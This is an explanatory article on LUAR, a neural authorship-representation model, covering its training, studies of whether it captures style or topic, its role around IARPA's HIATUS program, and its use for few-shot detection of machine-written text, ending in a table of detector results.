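# LUAR and style-based detection of machine-written text: the Johns Hopkins work and IARPA's HIATUS program

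## What is LUAR, how does it work, and what is its link to HIATUS?

LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, is a neural network for telling writers apart. It turns a collection of texts by one author into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and is trained to give collections by the same author similar vectors. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University published it in 2021 for authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two writing samples have the same author. This task comes up in plagiarism checks, forum moderation and disputes over who wrote old manuscripts. In 2024 several of the same researchers found that such vectors can also separate human writing from the output of language models.

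### From counting words to comparing vectors

Long before neural networks, statisticians studied authorship by counting. An analyst picks features in advance (punctuation habits, spacing, short runs of characters, function words), measures how often each one occurs in a text, and compares the rates. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) describe function words as those that serve a grammatical role: auxiliary verbs, prepositions, determiners, pronouns and conjunctions. Content words, such as nouns and main verbs, mostly depend on the topic. Two people who review the same blender will both write "blender", but how often each of them writes "although" depends more on habit. Wang and colleagues cite the classic study that used the counting method, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 work on the disputed *Federalist*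 essays.

Counting features requires somebody to guess which ones matter. A neural network can instead learn them from examples, which are easy to collect because websites attach a username to every post. But as Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) acknowledged at the outset of *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, nobody can read off which features the network relies on. It may have learned habits that a writer keeps everywhere, or quirks of the one website that supplied its training data.

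To compare two vectors, LUAR's users compute their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. To decide whether two texts share an author, the user sets a similarity threshold. To search for texts by the same author, the user ranks candidates by their similarity to a known sample. The 512 numbers in a vector have no meaning individually, and Wang and colleagues stress that a vector is meaningful only in relation to other vectors.

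Rafael Rivera Soto, first author of the 2021 paper, worked at Livermore, as did Barry Chen, Olivia Miano and Juanita Ordonez. Nicholas Andrews, Marcus Bishop and Aleem Khan were at Johns Hopkins. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) lists Rivera Soto under both institutions, and by then Bishop had moved to the US Department of Defense. Some of the group's papers shorten LUAR to UAR.

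### How LUAR computes a vector

LUAR works on collections of short documents, such as a series of Reddit comments from one account. If the input is a single long text, the user splits it into paragraphs and treats those as the collection.

During training, the program picks between 1 and 16 consecutive documents by an author, choosing larger numbers more often. From each document it takes a random excerpt of 32 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A full set of 16 excerpts is 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Choosing excerpts at random helps the network work on new text, and varying the number of documents prepares it for collections of any size.

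Each excerpt then goes through SBERT, a sentence encoder. Its language model, BERT, computes a set of features for every token, and a weighted average condenses those features into one vector of 768 numbers per excerpt. SBERT's developers designed it to capture meaning, which is nearly the opposite of what authorship work needs. Rivera Soto and colleagues used it only as a starting point and adjusted all of its parameters during training.

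There are now up to 16 vectors, one per excerpt. A self-attention layer recomputes each vector as a weighted mixture of them all. Max-pooling then merges them into one vector by keeping the largest value at each of the 768 positions, and a final linear layer turns that vector into 512 numbers. The output is the same size whether the author supplied one comment or sixteen, so a user can compare collections of different lengths.

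### The training objective

The training is contrastive: it pulls vectors of matching items together and pushes the others apart. In each step the program draws 128 authors at random and takes two collections by each, which makes a batch of 256. Every collection then has one match in the batch, the other collection by the same author, and 254 non-matches. Write s⁺ for the cosine similarity to the match and s⁻ for the similarity to a non-match. The loss for one collection is

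loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the 254 non-matches and τ, the temperature, is 0.01. The fraction in brackets works like a probability that the network picks the right partner out of 255 candidates. Training lowers the loss, which means raising that probability.

Suppose the true match has a similarity of 0.80 and all 254 non-matches have 0.75. Dividing by 0.01 turns the gap of 0.05 into a gap of 5 in the exponent, so each non-match weighs e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, times as much as the match. Together, the 254 non-matches weigh about 1.71 times as much. The match gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.71), or about 0.37, and the loss is about 1.0. If training widens the gap to 0.10, the probability rises to about 0.99 and the loss drops to about 0.01.

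The low temperature focuses training on the writers the network still confuses. With τ = 1, similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 would give the match a probability of 0.004, barely better than a blind guess. With τ = 0.01, a stranger at similarity 0.30 adds practically nothing to the sum, and the loss comes almost entirely from the strangers whose vectors lie closest to the author's own.

### Does a model trained on one website work on another?

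The 2021 paper's main question was whether a model that had learned authorship from one kind of text could recognise authors in another. Rivera Soto and colleagues assembled three bodies of text:

- Reddit comments, with a million training authors who had each written at least 100 comments;
- Amazon product reviews, with 100,000 authors for training and 35,000 for testing;
- fan fiction, with 278,169 stories by about 41,000 authors, of whom 16,456 had written exactly two stories and served for testing.

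Where the texts were dated, the researchers tested only on writing later than the training data. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising topics people were discussing at a particular time.

They trained one model on each source and tested it on all three. The test is a search. Given a collection by some author (the query), the model ranks a pool of other collections by cosine similarity. Recall-at-8 is the share of queries for which the single correct answer lands among the top eight. With 35,000 authors in the Amazon pool, blind guessing would manage that about once in 4,400 tries. The scores, in percent:

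| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
| Amazon | 68.9 | 82.5 | 28.9 |
| Fan fiction | 41.6 | 36.4 | 50.9 |

The Reddit model generalizes well to Amazon reviews and fan fiction, neither of which it was trained on. On each, it reaches more than 80% of the score of the model trained on that source. The Amazon model scores highest of the three on Amazon reviews but falls to 23.7 on Reddit. The fan fiction model does badly on both Reddit and Amazon reviews.

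Why should Reddit be the better teacher? Rivera Soto and colleagues offer two reasons, size and variety of topic. To test size, they retrained on only 100,000 Reddit authors, as many as the Amazon model had. The score on fan fiction fell to 36.7, practically level with the Amazon model's 36.4, so on this test the Reddit advantage came with the extra authors. But extra authors did little for Amazon. Enlarging that training set to 250,000 authors and then to 500,000 improved the fan fiction score by only about 1% each time. (To find that many, the researchers had to accept people who had written fewer reviews, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

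Reddit users appear to write about a wider range of subjects than Amazon reviewers or fan fiction authors do, so a model can't get far by matching subjects and has to use other features. A simple baseline, TF-IDF, compares texts by their distinctive words, so its score roughly measures how well a model can do using topic alone. When trained and tested on the same source, it scored 31.6 on Amazon and 31.4 on fan fiction but only 10.3 on Reddit, where LUAR's lead over it was largest. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the study didn't vary topic diversity while holding everything else fixed.

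Combining training sources helped in some cases and hurt in others. Adding Reddit comments to the Amazon training data raised the Amazon score from 82.5 to 84.8, and adding them to the fan fiction data raised the fan fiction score from 50.9 to 57.5. But adding fan fiction to the Reddit data lowered the Amazon score from 68.9 to 53.5, so more data doesn't seem to help if it is narrow.

While training on Amazon reviews, the researchers also replaced a random share of the tokens with a blank symbol, hoping to stop the network from relying on vocabulary peculiar to product reviews. Blanking 45% of the tokens raised the score on Reddit from 23.7 to 26.4 and left the Amazon score essentially unchanged. The Reddit score was still far below the 65.6 of the model trained on Reddit.

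The word "universal" in LUAR's name describes the aim of the research. The group found that neural authorship models "are not universal" in general, and that how well a model transfers depends heavily on its training data. In 2023, the group examined whether what transfers is really style.

### One recipe, several models

Wang and colleagues describe LUAR as an architecture plus a training procedure. Different training data yield different models, so results for "LUAR" in the literature do not all come from the same network. *LUAR-MUD*, rrivera1849's model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version with 82.5 million parameters, trained on the comments of a million Reddit users. The card lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free use, and 137,246 downloads in one month. PromptLayer's *LUAR-CRUD* page describes another version of the same size, trained on comments that five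 million Reddit users wrote between January 2015 and October 2019.

The 2024 detection paper used a model trained on five million Reddit users and added two variants. The researchers trained one on posts from Twitter and the question-and-answer network StackExchange as well as Reddit. They made the other by continuing the training on political posts, half written by people and half by older language models, and treated each language model as another author.

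Other groups have replaced the encoder altogether. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the LUAR training framework but swapped BERT for a model built on Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They used it to find the sentence where one author takes over from another. On the medium-difficulty part of a 2026 benchmark, LUAR training raised the F1 score from 0.613 to 0.682. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed changes and false ones. Sung and colleagues work at BBN, a lead contractor in the intelligence program HIATUS.

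### HIATUS

HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) is a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for US intelligence agencies. The program has two opposing tasks. Attribution systems search large collections for documents by a given author, and privacy systems rewrite a document so that attribution fails but the text stays readable and keeps its meaning. IARPA treats both as the same problem, finding what stays constant in a person's writing across different kinds of text. It makes the contractors' systems compete, and a privacy system does well if it defeats the other teams' attribution systems. The agencies want attribution to trace online influence campaigns and counterintelligence risks, and privacy to protect people whose writing could endanger them.

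The systems must also give explanations that non-experts can understand, for example by showing why they attribute a text to a particular author. IARPA's launch article, *HIATUS* (2022), presents this as one of the first big efforts in explainable language processing.

LUAR fits part of this design well. At a briefing for bidders in January 2022, IARPA ruled out methods that depend on a fixed set of features chosen by humans. It also proposed to score systems by how often a true match appears among the top eight results, which is essentially the measure used in the 2021 LUAR paper. But LUAR offers little explanation, since it returns a similarity score without reasons.

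IARPA launched the program on 27 September 2022. ODNI's official release, *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022), lists six lead contractors: Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Lawrence Livermore, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and a University of Maryland intelligence research laboratory formed the test team, which runs the contractors' software on documents the contractors have never seen. IARPA's fact sheet, *HIATUS* (2024), sets out a 45-month schedule, with 21 months for a first phase in English and 12 months for each of two later phases with further languages. The English documents also get shorter, from at least 350 words in the first phase to between 20 and 100 in the third (IARPA, 2025).

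### What connects LUAR to the program

LUAR predates HIATUS and is not a product of it. The LUAR paper appeared at a conference in November 2021, ten months before the program launched, and Rivera Soto and colleagues credited the Department of Energy and the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence at Johns Hopkins for their support. The 2023 paper on style does not credit HIATUS either, but the 2024 detection paper acknowledges IARPA's support "via the HIATUS Program" and gives a contract number.

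It is less clear who held that contract. Johns Hopkins was not among the six lead contractors. Before the program began, its language technology center looked for partners through IARPA's *HIATUS Teaming Information*, a list of organisations interested in bidding. The center's entry, which names Andrews as the contact, offers expertise in attribution and seeks partners with expertise in explanation, text generation and privacy. A separate Johns Hopkins group was scheduled to present at the bidders' briefing. The six lead contractors brought in more than 20 other institutions, so Johns Hopkins may have joined one of their teams, but IARPA's published lists do not include it in any formal role. The contract number in the detection paper belongs to a different series from the one that Sung and colleagues credit at BBN. That would fit with funding through Livermore's work on the test team, but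 this is a guess.

Livermore's part is better documented, and it included a small practical use of LUAR. The University of Maryland laboratory recruited people to write original documents for the program and had to make sure they weren't submitting chatbot output. For the first phase, Livermore supplied a tool that gave each document two scores for likely machine authorship, one from LUAR and one from RoBERTa, another language model. According to IARPA, the laboratory threw out documents based on the RoBERTa score. The laboratory recorded the LUAR score but didn't use it to reject documents.

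Detecting machine-written text has since become one of the program's advertised purposes. The US General Services Administration's *Experiments* page, which presents research projects to other agencies, lists it alongside attribution and privacy. IARPA has already given some of the program's software and data to several government agencies.

HIATUS was scheduled to run for 45 months from late 2022, so it should have ended between June and September 2026. But IARPA has not announced an end on its program page, and in December 2025 it was still waiting for the Arabic documents meant for the third phase. Two papers from October 2026 credit HIATUS-era IARPA contracts. One is the BBN paper, and the other is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), which lists HIATUS as a current funder of Xiang Ren's research. Papers often acknowledge funding months after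 the funded work was done, so these credits don't establish whether the program is still running.

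## Does LUAR measure style or topic, and how have other researchers judged it?

LUAR measures both style and topic. Its training rewards the network for finding anything that tells authors apart, and subject matter often does. Someone who posts about sourdough once will probably post about it again. A network that matched those posts by the word "sourdough" wouldn't need to learn anything about how that person writes. It would then fail to recognize the same author writing about tax law, and it might attribute two strangers' posts about baking to one person.

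Good scores on ordinary authorship tests therefore can't show whether a model has learned style. To find out, researchers have had to remove the content or the style from the text and see how the scores change.

### The group's own tests

Wang and colleagues ran three tests in 2023. The first two use the same kind of search as the 2021 study, but the score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1/M) Σ 1/rᵢ

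Here M is the number of queries and rᵢ is the position of the correct match for query i. A match in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2, and in tenth place as 1/10.

In the first test, Wang and colleagues hid the content of the training text by replacing every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb with a blank symbol, which removed 42% to 45% of the tokens. "The kettle slowly leaks on my counter" would become "The _ _ _ on my _". When they tested the resulting models on ordinary text, the MRR fell only slightly in some cases and rose in others. The fan fiction model improved on all three sources of text when the researchers hid only proper nouns, which are especially common in fan fiction.

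In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues chose which words to mask by how distinctive the words were of a document, instead of by part of speech. The Reddit model's score on Reddit fell only slightly, from 0.360 to 0.345. But the fan fiction model fell from 0.434 to 0.306 on fan fiction, and a model for Chinese posts from the social network Weibo fell from 0.559 to 0.434. They call the losses from heavy masking slight, which is fair for Reddit but not for the other two.

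The masking test shows that function words, punctuation and sentence structure carry enough information to identify many authors. An ordinary LUAR model also receives the content words, so the test doesn't show what that model relies on.

The second test addresses that by changing the queries instead of the training. The researchers used an automatic paraphraser to rewrite every sentence, then kept the eight documents out of each sixteen whose meaning was best preserved. If LUAR relies on style, it should now do poorly at finding the author. For comparison, they also tested SBERT, the meaning-based encoder that LUAR starts from.

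| Text | Encoder | MRR, original | MRR, paraphrased | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | LUAR | 0.263 | 0.026 | 90% |
| Reddit | SBERT | 0.043 | 0.026 | 40% |
| Fan fiction | LUAR | 0.325 | 0.139 | 57% |
| Fan fiction | SBERT | 0.203 | 0.167 | 18% |
| Amazon | LUAR | 0.266 | 0.025 | 91% |
| Amazon | SBERT | 0.165 | 0.069 | 58% |

LUAR would get an MRR of 0.263 if the match always ranked about fourth, and an MRR of 0.026 corresponds to about 38th. The Reddit comparison is weak because SBERT started so low that it had little room to fall. The fan fiction and Amazon comparisons are more convincing because SBERT started with usable scores on both, kept more of them than LUAR did, and ended up above LUAR. Bad paraphrases don't seem to explain the result, since how well a paraphrase kept the meaning had almost no correlation with how far the match dropped in the ranking.

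Wang and colleagues also compared LUAR models trained on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit users. The models that were better at finding authors lost more points when the text was paraphrased, which the researchers took as a sign that the improvement came partly from style. But all three models lost about 90% of their score, so the bigger losses may only reflect higher starting scores.

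The third test used LUAR on tasks it had not been trained for. One collection had texts labeled by style, such as Shakespeare, the Bible, song lyrics and transcribed speech, and the other had Reuters financial news labeled by topic. The task was to tell from the similarity of two samples whether they had the same label. LUAR did better than SBERT on style and worse on topic. Neither collection fully separates style from topic, since the Bible and song lyrics also differ in subject, and each reporter tends to cover the same beat. The difference between the two encoders is therefore more informative than either one's score.

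### When style and content conflict

Unlike these tests, a benchmark called STEL-or-Content forces the model to choose between style and content. For example, the reference sentence might be "I am unable to attend the meeting." One candidate, "cant make the meeting lol", has the same content in a different style. The other, "The museum does not open on Mondays", has the same formal style but different content. The model succeeds if it rates the museum sentence as closer to the reference. Guessing would score about 50%.

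LUAR scores 5. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, reported this figure while introducing LUSR, a newer style model from the same group. They compared LUAR with several rivals:

| Model | STEL-or-Content | STEL | Authorship verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 30 | 85 | 73 |
| CISR | 24 | 78 | 70 |
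| MSR | 6 | 82 | 73 |
| LUAR | 5 | 82 | 78 |

MSR is a newer authorship model trained on 4.5 million authors. CISR and StyleDistance were trained to ignore content. The training partly worked, but even StyleDistance relies on content more often than style when the two conflict.

The verification column gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over five years of PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions. AUC is the chance, here in percent, that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity than a different-author pair, so guessing scores 50. LUAR has the best result in the table.

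LUAR is the best at recognising authors but the worst at putting style before content. Its vectors seem to carry both kinds of information, and verification seldom requires a model to choose between them. Two texts by the same person often share some subject matter as well as a style, so both help. In STEL-or-Content, the wrong answer shares practically all of its content with the reference sentence, and that outweighs the style match.

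This also fits the paraphrase test, where the query and its match were different pieces of writing by the same author and shared much less content than a sentence and its paraphrase do. Once paraphrasing had removed the style, there was little left for LUAR to match.

The length of the text may contribute. Wang and colleagues argue that a writer's style shows only over a longer sample, and STEL uses single sentences. But LUAR scores 82 on the ordinary version of STEL, where the model must match two new sentences to two reference sentences in different styles. So it can detect style in a single sentence when the content doesn't favor the wrong match.

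### LambdaG, a simpler rival

Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, compared LUAR and six other methods with LambdaG, a much simpler method of their own. LambdaG first replaces content words with their parts of speech, which leaves mostly grammar. It then builds a statistical model of the known author's habits, estimating how likely each token is given up to nine tokens before it. It builds 100 comparison models from equally large samples of other people's sentences. Each token t in the disputed text gets a score:

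λ(t) = (1/100) Σ log [ P(t | preceding tokens; author) / P(t | preceding tokens; comparison model j) ]

where the sum runs over the 100 comparison models. If the author's model gives a comma after "however" a probability of 0.3 and every comparison model gives it 0.1, the comma adds log 3, or about 1.1. The total over all tokens is the evidence that the author wrote the text. An analyst can trace it back to particular phrases, which LUAR doesn't allow.

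Nini and colleagues ran two versions of LUAR, one adapted to text with the content words masked, to match LambdaG's input, and the other adapted to the original text. The table shows accuracy on seven of the twelve datasets and the average over all twelve. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | LambdaG | LUAR, masked text | LUAR, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.906 | 0.750 | 0.719 |
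| Stack forum posts | 0.873 | 0.680 | 0.614 |
| Academic papers | 0.782 | 0.593 | 0.704 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.921 | 0.829 | 0.876 |
| Blogs | 0.891 | 0.792 | 0.902 |
| IMDB | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| News | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.812 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.845 | 0.740 | 0.802 |

LambdaG beat the masked version of LUAR on every dataset and the original-text version on eight. LUAR's clearest win was on news, but it scored 23 percentage points higher there with the content words than without them, so topic may have helped a lot. The Stack dataset is the best check on the effect of topic, because its designers made the topics differ. LUAR's score on original text dropped to 0.614 there, and masking the content words improved it.

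The masked comparison puts LUAR at a disadvantage because the network learned from ordinary text and then had to adapt to masked text using fairly small datasets. A fairer comparison would have included a LUAR model trained on masked text from the start, like the ones Wang and colleagues built. LUAR did not have this disadvantage when it scored 0.614 on ordinary text.

### LUAR in the HIATUS program

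HIATUS contractors had to distinguish style from topic. Writers working for the program each produced documents in several genres, and in the hardest test, a system must find another document by the same author that differs in both genre and subject. In one example, the query is a set of instructions for making a curtain tie-back, and the right answer is a news report about an earthquake. The pool also contains other people's craft instructions and news reports.

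In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) of the University of Southern California tried to reduce the influence of topic when training SADIRI, a system inspired by LUAR. For each training author, they chose the two documents furthest apart in topic, and they left out authors whose documents didn't differ enough. They also filled each training batch with different authors who had written about similar topics, so that matching documents by topic would often give the wrong answer.

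Fincke and Boschee measured the share of queries with a correct document among the top eight results. Across genres, SADIRI scored 0.367, compared with 0.225 for a simplified version of LUAR trained on the same sources. Within a single genre, SADIRI scored 0.664 and the simplified LUAR scored 0.570. When they went back to choosing each author's two documents at random, SADIRI's score within a genre rose to 0.713, but its score across genres fell to 0.311. Using topic appears to help within a genre but hurt across genres. Masking the content words instead of choosing better training pairs lowered the simplified LUAR's score across genres to 0.199.

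Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, from the same institute, tested LUAR itself against larger models. These are their cross-genre results, as the percentage of queries with a correct document in the top eight:

| System | Long documents | Medium documents |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| LUAR | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| SADIRI | 26.0 | 34.0 |
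| Mistral, 12 billion parameters | 42.1 | 59.9 |
| Mistral with reranking | 48.3 | 68.4 |

In the last row, a second model compares the query directly with each of the top 100 candidates and reorders them. LUAR scores far below the newer systems but far above SBERT. Because matching by topic leads to the wrong people in this test, LUAR's lead over SBERT is good evidence that it captures some style. Agarwal and colleagues attribute its low score to its 32-token excerpts, its small language model and a training procedure that doesn't target changes of genre or include a search for authors who are easily confused. The later systems differ from LUAR in several of these ways at once, so the table can't show how much each one matters.

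LUAR also improves when trained on HIATUS data. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on documents by 4,142 HIATUS authors, which cut its equal error rate from 0.06 to 0.02. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

An error rate of 0.06 can be consistent with finding only 7.2% of authors. The two studies divided the data differently, and searching for an author is also the harder task. With a false-match rate of 6%, a search through 20,000 documents by other people would produce about 1,200 false matches, and the search fails if just eight of them rank above the right document.

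The BBN team's work adds some evidence about what LUAR training teaches, because the training helped more where topic was less useful. On the 2025 edition of their benchmark for detecting changes of author, Sung and colleagues found that LUAR training raised their Mistral model's F1 score by only 0.010 on easy documents, where the topic changes with the author. The gain was 0.040 on medium documents, which keep to related topics, and 0.031 on hard ones, which keep to a single topic and combine authors with similar styles.

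### Explaining the vectors

Alshomary and colleagues also tried to supply the explanations that HIATUS requires and LUAR lacks. They averaged each author's vectors and grouped similar authors into clusters. They used a language model to describe the style of every training document, then merged the descriptions into 1,470 features, such as "passive voice". They profiled each cluster by the features that were unusually common in it. To explain a new document, the system finds the nearest clusters and lists their features.

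To check that the clusters reflected what LUAR does, the researchers predicted authorship from a document's similarity to the clusters alone. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with LUAR's own, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative they tried. People who saw the explanations were also about 20% more accurate at identifying authors. But some of the features in the explanations, such as "mathematical equations", are closer to topic than to style.

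Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, object that explanations of this kind may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Their own system, also funded through HIATUS, starts with Gram2vec, which counts grammatical features that a person can check in the text. They then train LUAR to predict Gram2vec's error:

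final similarity = Gram2vec similarity + LUAR's correction

On Reddit, Gram2vec alone had an AUC of 0.63, the combination had 0.80, and LUAR alone had 0.84, the best of seven neural models. On Amazon reviews, the AUCs were 0.71, 0.90 and 0.91, respectively. The combination therefore keeps most of LUAR's accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues also calculate how much of each decision comes from the readable part, Gram2vec. For a same-author verdict, the share is (1 + s) / (1 + s + |c|), where s is the Gram2vec similarity and c is LUAR's correction. In one of their examples, s is 0.20 and c is 0.82, which gives a share of 0.59. That seems high, because Gram2vec alone had wrongly concluded that the texts had different authors, and LUAR's correction reversed the verdict.

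### How hard the problem remains

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested 47 neural models on authorship in ten languages, but did not include LUAR. Their results show that general-purpose models are far from solving the problem without special training. The best model at searching placed a correct document in the top five for 25.8% of queries, while a simple comparison of short character sequences did so for 19.7%. The best model at verification, a different one, had an equal error rate of 0.076.

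The best search score rose from 18.7% for texts of ten tokens or fewer to 54.3% for texts of more than 500. Genre made an even larger difference, with a best score of 83.8% on research papers and 11.9% on online shopping reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that authors write more consistently in some genres than in others. Topic could also explain part of the gap, because researchers tend to publish on the same subject for years and the benchmark doesn't require an author's documents to differ in topic.

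## How can a model trained on human authors detect machine-written text?

LUAR can treat each language model as one more author. It learned from human writing to judge whether two collections of text come from the same source, but the source doesn't have to be a person. If ChatGPT has a recognisable style, a few samples of its output can represent that style, just as a few comments can represent a Reddit user's. New text whose vector lies close to that of the ChatGPT samples probably came from ChatGPT too. Rivera Soto and colleagues presented this idea as a poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in May 2024.

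### The trouble with existing detectors

The obvious way to detect machine-written text is to train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing, but this stops working well on text from new models. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on political Reddit posts by people and by GPT-2 and OPT, two older families of freely available models. At thresholds that falsely flagged no more than 1% of human texts, it caught on average about 93% of new texts by those models, but only about 8% of texts by Llama-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released its own classifier for ChatGPT's output in January 2023 and later withdrew it, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

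Other detectors rely on word probabilities. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is, so its output tends to consist of words that language models rate as likely. One such detector, LogRank, runs a text through a language model, records each word's rank among the model's predictions, and averages the logarithms of those ranks. The top prediction has rank 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the hundredth has a logarithm of about 4.6. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. Ideally the detector would use probabilities from the model suspected of writing the text, but outsiders often can't get them, so Rivera Soto and colleagues had to use GPT-2 XL instead.

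With LUAR's vectors in place of RoBERTa, the classifier caught about 71% of text by the older models but, again, only about 8% by the newer ones. So good style vectors aren't enough by themselves. The detector also seems to need a few examples of the new model's writing to compare with.

### Do language models have a style?

The method depends on a model writing in much the same way whatever the user asks for. To make detection harder, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write Reddit posts as a teenager, a concerned citizen, a pragmatic realist and so on. The sentence pattern hardly changed with the persona. One post begins "As a concerned citizen, it's disheartening", and another begins "As a pragmatic realist, I understand".

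Rivera Soto and colleagues then plotted the vectors of human and machine posts in two dimensions. LUAR's vectors separated people from models, and models from one another, much better than those of SBERT, the meaning-based encoder. Squeezing hundreds of dimensions into two distorts distances, so the plot illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it works.

### From a few examples to a verdict

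Detection takes five steps:

1. The user collects a support sample, a few texts known to come from the model in question. A teacher might use essays with telltale invented facts, or ask the model to write some essays on the same assignment.
2. LUAR turns the whole support sample into one vector. The researchers call a group of documents that share a vector an episode.
3. LUAR does the same with the new text, which works best if there are several documents from the same source.
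4. The user computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
5. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, the user flags the new text as the model's work.

Suppose the teacher sets the threshold at 0.80. She would flag a student whose essays have a similarity of 0.87 to the ChatGPT sample, but not one whose essays score 0.55. To choose a sensible threshold, she also needs essays she knows students wrote, so she can check how often she would wrongly flag an honest student at each threshold.

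Users don't have to retrain LUAR when a new language model comes out. They only need a new support sample, ideally of the same kind of text as the documents they want to check.

A user who suspects several models can collect a support sample from each and compare the new text with all of them. The natural rule is to keep the closest match. Rivera Soto and colleagues write that they kept the "minimum score", but they don't explain whether a low score means a close match or a poor one. The scores were probably distances, because with cosine similarity the minimum would come from the model the text resembles least.

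### Three versions of LUAR

The researchers tested the detector with three versions of LUAR: one trained only on Reddit, one trained on Reddit, Twitter and StackExchange, and one trained on Reddit and then on older models' output. Only the last was trained to tell machine text from human text.

Twitter contributed 1.9 million authors to the second version and StackExchange only about 22,000. The training program therefore picked a site at random before picking an example from it, so that Reddit's billions of comments wouldn't crowd out StackExchange.

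The third version's extra training used about 441,000 posts by GPT-2 and OPT and as many by people. The researchers counted each model as a separate author, even two sizes of GPT-2. They used only posts about politics and cut each one to about 64 tokens so that the network couldn't tell people from machines by topic or length. When they trained a different detector without controlling for length, its score on Amazon reviews fell by about 9%.

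### The test texts

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the detectors on five datasets. They made the first by giving language models real Amazon reviews and asking for new ones in the same reviewer's style. The other four, made up of scientific abstracts, peer reviews, WikiHow guides and Wikipedia articles, came from M4, a public collection of human and machine text. They left out M4's Reddit posts because LUAR had trained on Reddit.

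The paper's main text lists Llama-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the models that imitated Amazon reviewers, but according to its appendix, GPT-4 was too expensive to use for this and wrote only Reddit posts. The appendix also lists GPT-4 among the models in M4, along with Cohere's model and open models such as BLOOMZ and Dolly. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

In each test, the researchers used one episode by a language model as the support sample. The detector then had to pick out the other episodes by that model from a pool that also contained all the human episodes. The researchers repeated this with different support samples and averaged the results. The pool contained no text by other language models, so the tests measure how well a detector distinguishes a model from people, not from other models.

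Each document had at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so an episode of five documents contains up to about 500 words and an episode of ten up to about 1,000.

### What pAUC measures

A stricter threshold falsely flags less human text but misses more machine text. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers often plot the share of machine text caught against the share of human text falsely flagged at every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the AUC.

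A detector can have an excellent ordinary AUC and still flag too much human text to be usable. When Rivera Soto and colleagues cut the documents to 32 tokens, LUAR had an AUC of 0.988, but at the threshold where it caught 95% of the machine text, it also flagged 5.3% of the human text. A school that checked 2,000 honest students at that threshold would falsely accuse about 106 of them.

The researchers therefore used pAUC, which counts only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. They computed it with a standard Python library, whose documentation page, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc auc score*, describes the result as a standardized partial AUC. The formula, which Gemfury's *test ranking* (a copy of the library's test code) credits to McClish in 1989, is

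pAUC = ½ [ 1 + (A − 0.00005) / (0.01 − 0.00005) ]

Here A is the area under the curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and 0.01. A perfect detector has an area of 0.01, and a random one has 0.00005. The formula rescales these to 1 and 0.5.

Reversing the formula converts a pAUC into the share of machine text the detector catches, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%. For a pAUC of 0.868, doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives 0.736. Multiplying that by 0.00995 and adding 0.00005 gives an area of about 0.00737. Dividing the area by the width of the range, 0.01, gives 0.737, or about 74%. The same calculation gives about 92% for a pAUC of 0.958. The first step alone gives a quick estimate.

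### How well did it work?

These are the average results for detecting a single model, with the conversion to the share of machine text caught:

| Detector | pAUC, 5 documents | pAUC, 10 documents | Caught, 5 documents | Caught, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR with Twitter and StackExchange | 0.886 | 0.968 | 77% | 94% |
| LUAR with older models' output | 0.877 | 0.940 | 76% | 88% |
| Prototypical Networks | 0.871 | 0.948 | 74% | 90% |
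| LUAR, Reddit only | 0.868 | 0.958 | 74% | 92% |
| CISR | 0.839 | 0.933 | 68% | 87% |
| LogRank | 0.764 | 0.775 | 53% | 55% |
| SBERT | 0.621 | 0.716 | 25% | 43% |

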